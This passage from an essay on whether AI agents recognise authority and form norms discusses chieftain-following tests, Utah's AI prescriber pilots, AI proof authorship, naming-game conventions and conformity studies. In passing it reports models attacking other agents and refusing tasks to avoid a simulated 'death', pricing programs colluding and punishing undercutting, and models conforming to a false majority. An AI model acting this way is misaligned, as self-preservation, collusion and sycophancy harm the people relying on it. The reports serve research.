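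In this theory, a participant has to find the source that others follow, predict its rulings and people's reactions to them, and act accordingly. None of this requires anything uniquely human, which is partly why Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell chose the theory for their essay on AI agents.

The drawback of the low requirement is that a purely self-interested agent has no reason to obey a court when nobody will punish it for disobeying. On Searle's account, the duty is still a reason to obey. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell deal with this by asking AI agents to be compliant as well as competent, but that adds compliance to the theory's self-interested agent.

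The theory also makes it hard to distinguish authority from effective control. A gang leader whose rulings were clear, steady and impartial could coordinate punishment as well as a court does. The theory's defenders can fairly reply that they are explaining how order lasts, not who deserves to be obeyed.

*Full-Stack Alignment* also objects to models that describe people only by their preferences, because they record what people choose but not why. Suppose some staff want to let residents keep cats for company, and others object because of allergies. A ranking of options shows that they disagree, but not that a cat-free wing might satisfy everyone. An agent that only predicted the manager's ruling could obey it but could not help anyone improve it.

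### Which chieftain does the village follow?

Both theories imply that a participant must be able to tell who has authority. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in agents running on GPT-4, then a leading model.

The newcomer joins a farming community called Skymeadow and learns only that it should be a good citizen. The villagers can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. The researchers told the agents that the community does better if everyone harvests the same crop, although the game didn't calculate any such gain. At the start of each step, one or more chieftains announce what to harvest. The other villagers follow scripts and criticise anyone who acts differently from them.

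Some newcomers had an extra component called the normative module. (*Reading the Room* later used the same name for components that edit a newcomer's messages.) For each possible action, the module prompts the model to predict whether the community would criticise it and whether each chieftain would. It then gives more weight to chieftains whose judgements match the community's. Suppose three chieftains start with a weight of 1 and each mismatch halves a chieftain's weight. If Chieftain Ophilia always matches the community and the other two never do, after three steps she has a weight of 1 and they have ⅛ each, which gives her 80% of the total.

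The researchers ran two experiments and measured what the newcomer harvested once its behaviour had settled, after four to eight steps.

| | One chieftain, whom the villagers ignore | Several chieftains, one of whom the villagers all follow |
|---|---|---|
| What a good citizen does | Ignores the chieftain | Follows the same chieftain as the villagers |
| Newcomer with the module | Often obeyed when there was one villager, but almost never when there were five | Harvested the right crop at least 90% of the time |
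| Newcomer without it | Often obeyed, despite criticism | Often failed to settle on the right crop, especially with few villagers |

Obeying the ignored chieftain isn't clearly a mistake when there is only one villager. As Sarkar and colleagues point out, the community then consists of the newcomer, the chieftain and one person who disagrees with the chieftain.

The experiment shows that the module helped, but it is weaker evidence that the newcomer recognised authority. The chieftain whom everyone followed seems to have recommended apples throughout, so a newcomer could have scored perfectly by copying its neighbours and ignoring all the chieftains. The villagers' criticism could also reveal which chieftain to follow. In one example, a villager scolds Darcy for continuing to disobey Chieftain Ophilia. The module's questions also contain the idea that some chieftains matter more than others,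 which a newcomer without the module would have had to think of by itself.

A better test would have Ophilia announce a switch from apples to plums and make the newcomer choose before anyone else has harvested. A newcomer that had only copied its neighbours would still pick apples, while one that had recognised Ophilia's authority would pick plums. If a different chieftain announced the switch, the newcomer that recognised Ophilia's authority would keep picking apples.

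### A supplier accused of not paying its taxes

Real authorities are harder to identify than chieftains. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell imagine an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer by price, quality and reliability. In one scenario, a long-standing supplier is suspected of not paying taxes. They vary the source of the suspicion, which makes the scenario a good basis for a test.

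Suppose the supplier has made the best offer and only one sentence about it changes between versions. The first three rows below follow their scenario, and the last two are additions that would make the test stricter.

| What the agent learns | A sensible response | A mistake the version could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Many people on social media accuse the supplier of not paying its taxes | Look for an official finding and keep buying meanwhile | Treating a crowd as a court |
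| A lower court has found the supplier guilty | Tell the retailer, and check whether an appeal is under way | Treating a court as one more opinion |
| The supplier has voiced political support for not paying taxes | Ignore it | Punishing an opinion |
| A higher court has overturned the guilty verdict | Treat the supplier as before | Reacting to the word "guilty" |
| A website calling itself the People's Tax Tribunal has found the supplier guilty | Treat it like the social media accusations | Trusting an official-sounding name |

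The tester should make the social media accusations long and angry and the court's finding short and dry. An agent that reacts to the amount of criticism will then drop the supplier over the accusations and overlook the finding.

The tester should not score the agent simply on whether it drops the supplier after the lower court's verdict. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell stress that such cases are ambiguous and that communities differ. Some would expect a retailer to stop buying at once, and others would expect it to wait for the appeal. The tester could first show the agent how other retailers have responded to similar verdicts, then check whether it follows their practice. Differences in the agent's responses between versions are informative even without an agreed right answer, because in most communities a court's finding should carry more weight than a website's.

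A second scenario from the essay tests whether the agent complies when the ruling goes against its own side. A supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills and wants the money before it delivers the next order. In one version the supplier depends on the retailer's business, and in the other the retailer depends on the supplier. An agent that pays only in the second version is responding to bargaining power instead of the court. An agent that pays in both may still be protecting the retailer's reputation, so the tester should add a version in which no other business will hear about the debt.

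### Institutions that an AI agent could ask

A human buyer unsure about the supplier could ask a lawyer or a colleague, or follow the case in the press. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want AI agents to have equivalents that work at machine speed. Some would extend existing services. Certificate authorities, which verify the identity of websites, could also certify that an agent meets certain standards of behaviour, and withdraw the certificate if it no longer does. Reputation systems like those on shopping sites could record how an agent has behaved.

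Their new proposal is the Model Specification Institution. It would work in roughly four steps:

1. A democratic procedure, and not an AI developer, decides who takes part, for example in a citizens' assembly, an expert panel or a jury.
2. The participants write a document that sets out what agents may and may not do.
3. The institution produces examples of acceptable behaviour that developers can use for training.
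4. When an agent meets an unclear case, it sends a question and gets a ruling, either from a jury or from a system that predicts what a jury would decide.

A retailers' association could set one up to commit its members' agents to ignoring political pressure when they choose suppliers. Members could decide whether to join. A state could run another to tell agents whether a court order is valid, and could require all agents to respect the answer.

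If an agent could ask such institutions whether a verdict stands, it would no longer need to guess. A test would then have to measure whether the agent notices that a case is unclear and knows which institution to ask. If the association's answer conflicted with the state's, the agent would again face Skymeadow's problem of choosing between chieftains.

The predicted jury is probably the hardest part to get right. Predicting a verdict is easier than convening a jury, so most agents would rely on predictions most of the time, and people's actual judgements could come to differ from the predictions without anyone noticing. The essay proposes regularly checking the predictions against real juries. That would help if the cases included new kinds of dispute, where predictions based on old verdicts are most likely to be wrong.

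### Making rules as well as following them

People in institutions also change the rules. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) studies how language models make laws by adapting Nomic, a game in which players amend the rules as they play. The models read a short case about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every model proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. The model whose proposal wins gets 10 points, and models that tie get 5 each.

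The experiment used ten open models, sometimes in mixed groups and sometimes in groups of five copies of one model. In the mixed groups, 90 of 120 rounds produced a winner. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. Models in these groups voted for themselves between 3% and 44% of the time. Among copies of itself, Llama 2 voted for itself 87% of the time and Qwen3 74%.

Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity makes models less self-centred, but two features of their design could also explain the result. First, an agent that votes at random chooses itself 20% of the time in a group of five but only 10% in a group of ten. Second, the scoring rewards self-voting, so it may have been a good strategy. If all five copies vote for themselves, they tie and earn 25 points in total, whereas a clear winner earns only 10.

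The researchers also report that votes formed a denser network among copies (0.25 of all possible links) than in mixed groups (0.11). One vote per agent produces these figures in groups of five and ten respectively, so the difference is not evidence about the models.

A larger problem is that the winning rules never bound anyone. *NomicLaw* has no amendments or appeals, and Hota and Jokinen don't claim that the models understand law. The game shows that models can propose rules and persuade other models to vote for them. A test of whether they treat a rule as binding would have to let winning proposals change the game, as they do in Nomic. If the group banned voting for oneself, for instance, the tester could record whether the models that had opposed the ban obeyed it, and whether they tried to repeal it by the proper procedure or just ignored it.

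### Utah's AI prescriber

In October 2026 Utah gave an AI system a role that the law normally reserves for people. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had approved a system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. Adults can get creams and other skin treatments without visiting a doctor, but the system doesn't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

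ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a sample every week. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

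The state is mainly checking whether the system prescribes as a doctor would. The stages protect best against common mistakes. A system that made a serious mistake with 1% of patients would have about a 37% chance of treating the first 100 without one, and a chance below 1% of treating the first 500 without one. Rarer mistakes could easily go unnoticed until the weekly samples, which would also miss many of them. The consumer group Public Citizen made a related objection to several of Utah's pilots in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review becomes intermittent instead of continuous.

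The pilot provides little evidence about whether the system recognises the limits of its role. According to the company, it can choose only from treatments that people have approved in advance. This restriction would keep it within its authority even if it didn't recognise those limits. An earlier Utah pilot involves more judgement. In that pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions and has to pass a case to a doctor if it is complex or the information conflicts. A tester could examine this judgement by having a patient claim that her own doctor has already agreed to a stronger drug. The system should recognise that the patient's claim can't extend its authority.

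The Doctronic pilot also led to a dispute over who could decide. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that overseeing refills was a task for licensed practitioners and that nobody had consulted the board. The next day the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*. It replied that doctors were still approving every renewal, that the board had only an advisory role, and that the board could issue such recommendations only from a public meeting. In Searle's terms, the members' request would count as the board's advice only if they made it in a public meeting.

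An AI agent that judged authority by expertise would have sided with the board, just as a confused assistant might obey a visiting cousin because she is the better nurse. Even the state's authority has limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it can't make such an agreement without the agency that regulates the industry concerned. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke pointed out that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the Nolla system counted as a medical device that needed federal permission.

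Under the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla Health* (2026), the AI system has one of a prescriber's powers, but Nolla Health has the duties that go with it. The company is fully responsible for monitoring and running the service, and it may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. The agreement lasts twelve months, and in it the state disclaims any endorsement of the technology.

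### An AI system as the author of a proof

Mathematicians have faced the opposite situation, in which an AI system does the work but many of them refuse to call it an author. A 2026 paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, lists only OpenAI as its author. When Anthropic announced an alternative result, a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that Anthropic's model Claude was now an author too.

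Thousands of mathematicians have taken a different position by signing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The declaration calls on mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to give neither credit nor responsibility to automated systems. Under its terms, human authors remain responsible for making sure that a paper's arguments are correct and that it cites earlier work properly.

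The mathematicians in the authorship dispute know which results came from machines, unlike those in Pantsar's proposed test. They can check a proof without knowing anything about its author, and often a computer can check it for them. So showing that a system is good enough at mathematics doesn't settle whether it should be an author.

Most publishers don't allow AI authors, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools can't take responsibility for a paper. This is a good reason if responsibility means facing the consequences of a false proof, since any penalty would fall on the people who run the system. But current models can often answer questions and correct errors, so the reason is weaker if that is what responsibility means.

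The same post discusses OpenAI's geometry paper. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argued that the result belonged to the whole company and that it would be unfair to single out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Naming a company provides someone to hold liable but doesn't show who understands the argument well enough to defend it, which is one reason the Leiden Declaration calls for results to have specific authors.

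Some mathematicians declined to sign the declaration because they would credit an AI system that had produced a valid proof. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* replies that insisting on human authorship is a political position and doesn't follow from any universal concept of an author. That fits Searle's account, on which an author is whoever the community accepts as one, so neither side can settle the dispute by pointing to what the system did.

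Much of the disagreement comes from using "author" to mean both whoever found a result and whoever will answer for it. Mathematicians could record these separately, naming the system that found a proof and the people who vouch for it. The declaration's supporters would still object to crediting the system, partly because a model's proof draws on published human work that the model may not cite.

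## Whether groups of AI systems have norms of their own

People made the authorship rules that mathematicians are arguing about, and researchers chose the norms in the newcomer tests, such as which door was off limits in the café and which symbol the debaters required. But AI agents increasingly deal with one another, and they might settle on norms that nobody gave them. Suppose that several care homes use AI agents to order food and that their suppliers use AI agents too. After a few months, all the agents confirm every order twice and never haggle over milk. This could be a norm among the agents, or just a habit they share because they run on the same model.

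### Looking for norms without assuming human minds

Researchers who study animals have a similar problem. Westra and Andrews argue in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* that the debate about animal norms is stuck because theorists tie norms to different mental capacities. Some require an animal to represent a rule. Others look for a particular kind of feeling, and Tomasello requires shared intentionality. If someone proved that chimpanzees represent rules, Tomasello's side could reply that this isn't enough, and those who explain norms by feelings could say it was never necessary.

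Westra and Andrews propose identifying the group's behaviour before investigating the psychology. They define a normative regularity as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community". Members maintain a pattern socially if their reactions give one another a reason to keep to it. These reactions can be rewards, such as praise and inclusion, or sanctions.

Physical surroundings and social pressure can support the same behaviour. Skiers mostly stay on the marked runs because these lead to the lifts and the car park, but the ski patrol may also scold anyone who leaves them. Westra and Andrews count staying on the runs as a normative regularity, even though many skiers would do it without knowing of any rule.

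This approach has worked before. *In search of animal normativity*, by Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, compares the current debate about animal norms to a 1990s debate about animal culture, in which sceptics held that culture required teaching and imitation. Researchers got past the dispute by agreeing on how to recognise a behavioural tradition before asking how animals learned it. They have since found traditions in species from chimpanzees to fruit flies.

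Westra and colleagues suggest testing whether animals maintain a pattern socially by recording how bystanders react to those who break it, and whether animals conform more when others can see them. They describe two female chimpanzees who joined a zoo group whose females walk with their arms crossed. One newcomer soon adopted the walk, and two years later she seemed better integrated than the other, who hadn't. The group may have rewarded her for conforming, but a sociable chimpanzee might also copy more and make friends more easily. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, accept that the evidence for norms in animal communities is so far only suggestive.

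### Three tests for a group

Anagnou and Salge apply this approach to AI systems, which may also sustain norms in ways people don't. In their account, agents can maintain a pattern socially only if they can influence one another, have something at stake and can affect one another's stakes. A stake is anything an agent acts as if it cares about. For example, an agent has a stake in its score if it changes its behaviour when its score is threatened, whether or not it feels anything.

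Anagnou and Salge derive three tests from this, given here with descriptive names:

| Test | Question | What a "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Does the agents' behaviour become more alike? | There is no regularity to explain |
| Removal | Does the regularity disappear when agents can no longer affect one another's stakes? | It isn't a norm, unless the same community maintained it earlier |
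| Repetition | Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different outcomes? | The way the agents interact leaves only one outcome |

The exception in the removal test covers norms that people have absorbed. Someone who waits for the walk signal at an empty crossing is still following a norm, even though nobody is there to object.

If animals all drink at the same waterhole because there is no other water, they pass the convergence test but fail the removal test. They would keep drinking there even if none of them could reward or punish another.

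The race for speed in financial trading fails only the repetition test. The firm that reacts first to a price change takes the profit, so its rivals have to become faster too. A fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. The pressure is social, since a firm without competitors would have no reason to pay for such speed. But competition pushes every market that trades continuously towards the fastest available technology. A group of slow firms would lose out to the first fast one and have no way to punish it. Anagnou and Salge cite an argument by Budish and colleagues that the race would end if markets traded in frequent batches instead.

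Calvano and colleagues had learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs kept prices above the competitive level and punished undercutting with temporary price wars. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. Human groups can also settle on different practices under similar conditions. In a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, nearly all the landowners and labourers within a village divided the harvest in the same way, but villages with similar soil and rainfall divided it differently.

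### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied whether language models could form a convention without anyone coordinating them. In each round, the researchers paired two agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chose one of ten names, each a single letter. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds and instructions to maximise its points, but was not told that it belonged to a population.

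Two agents choosing at random match one time in ten, so each can expect to lose 35 points per round:

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\times 100+\tfrac{9}{10}\times(-50)=10-45=-35$$

An agent does better by choosing a popular name. If a share q of its possible partners use a name, choosing that name earns on average:

$$100q-50(1-q)=150q-50$$

An agent's expected payoff from using a name is above zero once more than a third of the other agents use it, and reaches 100 points when they all do. An agent that then chose a different name would lose 50 points, 150 points worse than if it had used the same name as the others. Every agent therefore has a reason to use whichever name is most common, even though the game doesn't reward the population as a whole for agreeing.

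Populations of all four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama) settled on a shared name, as did populations of up to 200 agents, so the convention passes the convergence test. It narrowly passes the repetition test, because different runs ended with different names but some names won far more often than others. When the researchers offered the whole alphabet, it failed the repetition test, because the population always chose A, which individual agents already strongly preferred.

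Anagnou and Salge count the removal test as passed because the agents can affect one another's scores. But they infer this from the rules of the game, which is weaker evidence than taking the scores away and watching what happens. Ashery and colleagues provide some direct evidence from a related experiment. Once a population had settled on one of two names, they added agents that always used the other. When there were enough of them, everyone else switched, so the convention did depend on what partners chose. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the name. In a comparable experiment with people, it was about 25%.

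This doesn't show what would happen without scores. An agent whose last five rounds all include the letter M might keep choosing M because language models tend to continue patterns. The convention would still count as a norm under the exception for earlier maintenance, but the agent would not have absorbed it the way the person at the empty crossing has.

The agents also never react to a deviation. They choose names without knowing their partner's choice, and both lose points under the scoring rule if the names differ. Westra and Andrews would accept this as social maintenance, since they count keeping to the right on a busy staircase, where the difficulty of going against the flow is the penalty. Southwood and Eriksson would probably call the result a convention, because no agent holds another to account. The naming game is good evidence that language models can form conventions, but not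 that they enforce them.

### Larger groups and fewer outcomes

Some names became the group's convention more often than others, even when individual agents had no favourite. Ashery and colleagues traced one such case with Llama 3.1 and the names Q and M. Agents with no memory chose the two about equally often. After a match, agents nearly always repeated their choice, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. The imbalance appeared after two mismatches, so a test of single agents' first choices would have missed it. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1%.

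Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, examined such imbalances in larger populations. They used the same points and memory length but only two words at a time, such as "short" and "tall", so an agent could have only 1,365 different memories. They recorded the probability that each of four models would choose each word given every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations far too large to run with the models themselves.

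Larger populations settled on the same word more consistently from run to run. In simulations, GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 62.6% of runs with a small population and in every run with a large enough one. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Populations sometimes settled on a word that individual agents didn't prefer. Llama agents on their own favoured "straight" over "gay", for example, but populations of six or more tended towards "gay".

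The main reason is that luck matters less in a large group. If each agent has a 52% chance of choosing a certain word at the start, that word will be ahead after the first choices in about 58% of groups of 25, but in practically every group of 10,001. Small imbalances in how agents respond to their memories build up in the same way.

Anagnou and Salge conclude that above the critical size the shared word is no longer a norm, because repeated runs can't produce a different one. In some cases, a population that began with the other word would have kept it, but they don't count this because populations that start from scratch never settle on it.

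The repetition test is too strict as a definition of a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026), human norms may have some universal features, such as prohibitions of incest and battery. If every society punishes battery, the repetition test would imply that the prohibition isn't a norm. The test is more useful for measuring whether a norm's content comes from the group's history or from what its members already had in common. By that measure, the large populations' words came mostly from what the agents already had in common, because anyone with the model's recorded probabilities could have predicted the words before the agents met.

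Larger groups don't always agree. Large simulated Llama populations never agreed on whether to use "old" or "young", or "less" or "more", so they failed even the convergence test. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a finding by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia that agents agree on an arbitrary choice only below a certain group size, which depends on the model. In that study, agents could see the state of the whole population, so the limit may not apply when they meet in pairs.

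In both sets of naming games, each population consisted of copies of a single model. The care homes and their suppliers would probably use agents from several companies, and it is unclear whether a mixed population would be as predictable.

### Agreeing with peers who cannot react

People also converge because they dislike disagreeing with everyone around them. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after several others, who were secretly working for him, had all given the same wrong answer. Participants often gave that answer too.

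Zhu, Zhang and colleagues adapted this experiment in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024). They took questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then made it the last speaker in a written discussion where all the others gave the same wrong answer. The model often switched to that answer, and was more likely to switch when there were more speakers. When the other speakers disagreed with each other, adding more of them made little difference to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so unanimity seems to have caused the switching.

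Other experiments have also found that language models conform to a majority. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) found that Llama3-70B's conformity fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six to three. But Qwen2-72B conformed more when one of the six dissented, whereas people conform much less when there is a single dissenter. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) found that leading models still conform, by asking them the same question many times with and without a false consensus.

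These results show a regularity but not a norm among AI systems. The other speakers are text written in advance. The model can't affect them, and they can't reward or punish it, so there is no social maintenance to remove.

A model might also switch for the sensible reason that several people who agree are often right. Psychologists call this informational conformity and distinguish it from normative conformity, going along to be accepted or to avoid conflict. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, most questions had a correct answer and models conformed more when they were less certain, so either kind of conformity could explain the switching.

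*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by asking six models a question with no correct answer. A meeting of 20 participants has to decide whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt tells the model that it privately prefers one fruit and that the people it has asked prefer the other. The researchers then changed a sentence or two about the situation and compared how often the model voted against the preference it was given.

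| What the changed wording tells the model | Models that conformed more, out of six |
|---|---|
| The ballot is named, not secret | 4 |
| The vote will count in its performance review | 5 |
| It will go on working with the people it asked | 4 |
| The people it asked have seen the room's walls and lighting | 5 |

The last row concerns information. The other three describe social consequences, which made most of the models more likely to conform. GPT-5.1 barely responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the performance review. Llama-3.1-8B never conformed, and Llama-3.1-70B already conformed every time when the ballot was named, so mentioning future colleagues could not raise its score.

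The named ballot resembles a test that Westra and colleagues suggested for animals, which checks whether they conform more when others can see them. It is good evidence that many models treat being observed as a reason to agree. The exact rates are weaker evidence, because although Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, they set the randomness of five models to zero or nearly zero, so those models mostly repeated the same answer. A different fruit or wording might have changed that answer.

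The researchers also recorded how the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B changed when the ballot became named and when the peers became better informed. The two changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers and became similar only in the last five. Bito and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of conformity may work differently inside the model. But the wording involved ballots and names in one case and walls and lighting in the other, so some of the difference may reflect only the subject of the sentences.

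### Stakes from the experimenter and stakes from training

The agents in the naming game tried to earn points because the researchers told them to. The donor, metanorm and public goods games also had a score or a described payoff. Anagnou and Salge think such experiments show that language models can sustain norms when someone gives them a stake, but not which norms they would form without one. An agent that buys food for a care home may have no score. It might be told to get a good deal, while its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. The norms that develop among many such agents will depend partly on whether the instructions or the training influences them more.

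Anagnou and Salge use the term "emulated" for stakes that come from training. A model learns from text by people who cared about fitting in, and may then act as if it cared too. Developers then train it to give answers that people like, which can make it act as if pleasing users mattered. In the conformity experiments, training models to follow instructions sharply reduced conformity in Gemma-2 and Llama-3, so their tendency to conform probably came from the text they first learned from. Mistral and Qwen2 conformed little even before that training, so not every model acquires the tendency to the same extent.

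Two other studies that Anagnou and Salge discuss are less convincing. In one, Laurito and colleagues found that language models choosing between product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries preferred those written by language models more often than human raters did. This shows that the models had a preference, but nobody threatened anything they might have cared about, so it is weak evidence that they have a stake.

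Masumori and Ikegami came closer to testing whether AI agents have something at stake. They told agents in a simulated world that they would die if their energy fell below zero. When a task required crossing a deadly zone, compliance fell to 33% in GPT-4o and several other models. The strongest models also attacked other agents when food was extremely scarce, in some cases more than 80% of the time. But the threat of death was in the prompt, so the models may have been continuing a survival story in the usual way.

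Anagnou and Salge accept that training is itself social maintenance, since people reward the answers they approve of. But they argue that the reward is gone once the model is in use, and that the agents showing the behaviour never maintained it among themselves. They contrast these agents with a child who picks up a norm by imitation after people have stopped enforcing it. The child belongs to the community that once enforced the norm, and that community can still react if she breaks it.

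The reply depends on who belongs to the community. Westra and Andrews leave this to researchers, who have to justify their choice. Developers do retrain models that behave badly, which looks much like a lasting community correcting its members. If developers and users count, a chatbot's politeness could be a norm of a mixed community of people and machines, though not one that the machines had formed on their own.

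A tester could replace the scripted peers with real agents to find out whether an inherited tendency can support such a norm. Twenty agents might vote on the fruit every day, see how the others had voted and choose whom to work with next, without earning points for agreement. For the removal test, the tester would make the ballots secret and assign partners at random. For the repetition test, the tester would start again with new groups and record whether some settle on bananas and others on apples. Anagnou and Salge recommend comparing models before and after fine-tuning in such groups. They also propose replaying the records of agents already at work, with the agents' influence on one another removed.

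Anagnou and Salge warn that language models may apologise when sanctioned and then carry on as before, so the tester should count votes and ignore promises. If harsher sanctions lengthen the apologies without changing the agent's behaviour, the sanctions aren't affecting anything the agent has a stake in.

### Whether the definition admits too much

Westra and Andrews accept that the marching of Mormon crickets counts as a normative regularity under their definition, since the crickets' behaviour towards one another keeps them all marching. Swarms set off when they have exhausted the local protein and salt, which leaves other crickets as the main source of both. Each cricket chases the one in front and flees the one behind, and those that stop risk being eaten. Many people will see the inclusion of crickets as a sign that something is wrong with the definition.

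Critics think groups of AI systems lack a sense that a rule binds everyone. *The emergence of human prosociality* argues that primates have nothing resembling norms. A low-ranking monkey may leave a dominant one's food alone, but experience and fear of retaliation are enough to make it do so. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on normativity, similarly describes norms as standards of correctness that don't depend on anyone's preferences and have authority without coercion. On either account, avoiding a penalty isn't enough to count as following a norm.

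Westra and Andrews reply that simple mechanisms also sustain some human norms. For example, a person may learn to walk on an escalator only because people jostle those who stand still. *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* takes the middle position that compliance and enforcement together are enough for implicit normativity, but that explicit normativity also requires language, because people need it to comment on one another's conduct.

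The repetition test narrows the definition, though not in the way the critics want. It would probably exclude marching, if every starving swarm marches, but it would still include Calvano's pricing programs, which settled on different prices in different runs and punished undercutting. Those programs have no concept of a fair price or a broken rule, and each punishes only rivals that reduce its own profits.

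Whether this matters depends on what the definition is for. A competition regulator needs to know whether the programs are keeping prices high and whether threats sustain the arrangement, and the tests can establish both. But the same result would be of little use to someone deciding whether the ordering agents could be trusted to keep to a shared standard when they could get away with cheating.

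Westra and Andrews suggest that researchers who want a narrower category can add further behavioural requirements, such as that the pattern outlasts its enforcement, or that members also hold one another to enforcing it, as with a metanorm. Testing the first requirement on language models takes an extra precaution because they tend to continue patterns. The tester could end the penalties and clear the agents' record of recent rounds, leaving only a note of what the group's practice had been. An agent that kept to the practice because of the note would not be repeating its recent choices or avoiding a penalty, although it might be treating the note as an instruction.

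## What behaviour can prove about a participant

An agent that keeps to its group's practice after the penalties have ended could still be imitating. Language models learn from many examples of people making promises, defending their decisions and apologising, so they can produce the outward signs of taking part in a norm whether or not it binds them. Some sceptics conclude that behaviour alone can never show whether an agent is bound by a norm or only imitating.

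### The argument from commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues in five steps that language models can't be morally responsible:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to recognise its actions as its own.
3. An agent that meets these conditions has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
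4. Language models don't meet them.
5. Language models therefore can't be morally responsible.

Keshet contrasts someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver is open to blame, because only the deceiver has committed to a course of action. Keshet then uses a thermometer that shows 22°C to explain what it is for a thought to mean something to its owner. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but has not made a mistake, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has.

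The fourth step depends on how models produce text. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a program then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a care assistant asks whether to tell a resident's daughter that he fell, and the model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. If asked ten times, it will output "yes" about six times. Keshet argues that this variety looks like choice although nothing has weighed the alternatives. He thinks the same of models that write out their reasoning first, because they produce the reasoning in the same way.

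The sampling matters less to this argument than the title suggests. Developers can turn off the randomness so that the model always picks the most probable token. It would then say "yes" every time, and Keshet would still deny that it had chosen. He also accepts that free will doesn't require unpredictability. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a model's internal states mean nothing to the model.

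To support this claim, Keshet describes training as learning to predict text that people wrote, and says that models don't sample their own outputs at that stage. This leaves out the later training to give answers that people like, which is closer to how a newcomer learns a norm from others' reactions. Learning this way doesn't prove that anything has meaning for the model, but describing the model as a text predictor doesn't rule that out. A nurse's brain is also a collection of cells whose firing is partly random, and Keshet allows that physical processes may give rise to meaning, so he needs to show why the processes in a model can't.

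Keshet says a model may, for example, assert that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking one, without any capacity to reconcile the two. A tester could check this by showing the model both statements and recording whether it withdraws one and sticks to the revised view in later cases. Keshet could reply that even a successful reconciliation would be simulated, but then he couldn't use a failure as evidence against the model.

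His conclusion also concerns moral responsibility, which is narrower than taking part in norms. On Gilbert's account of joint commitment, an agent that can't commit can't act jointly either. Hadfield and Weingast's theory doesn't require commitment, so under it a model could take part in norms without being responsible for anything.

The sceptics have a stronger argument about imitation. A language model that tries to bring back a partner who has stopped playing might be repeating something it has read, unlike a toddler who does the same. How much a behaviour proves depends on how much more likely a committed system is to show it than an imitator. Suppose a tester initially thinks the two equally likely. If a committed system would apologise for a violation 95% of the time and an imitator 90%, an apology raises the probability of commitment from 50% to about 51%. If a committed system would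 avoid repeating the violation 90% of the time and an imitator only 30%, avoiding it raises the probability from 50% to 75%. These figures are invented, but they show why testers should look for behaviour that is hard to produce by imitation.

### Giving and asking for reasons

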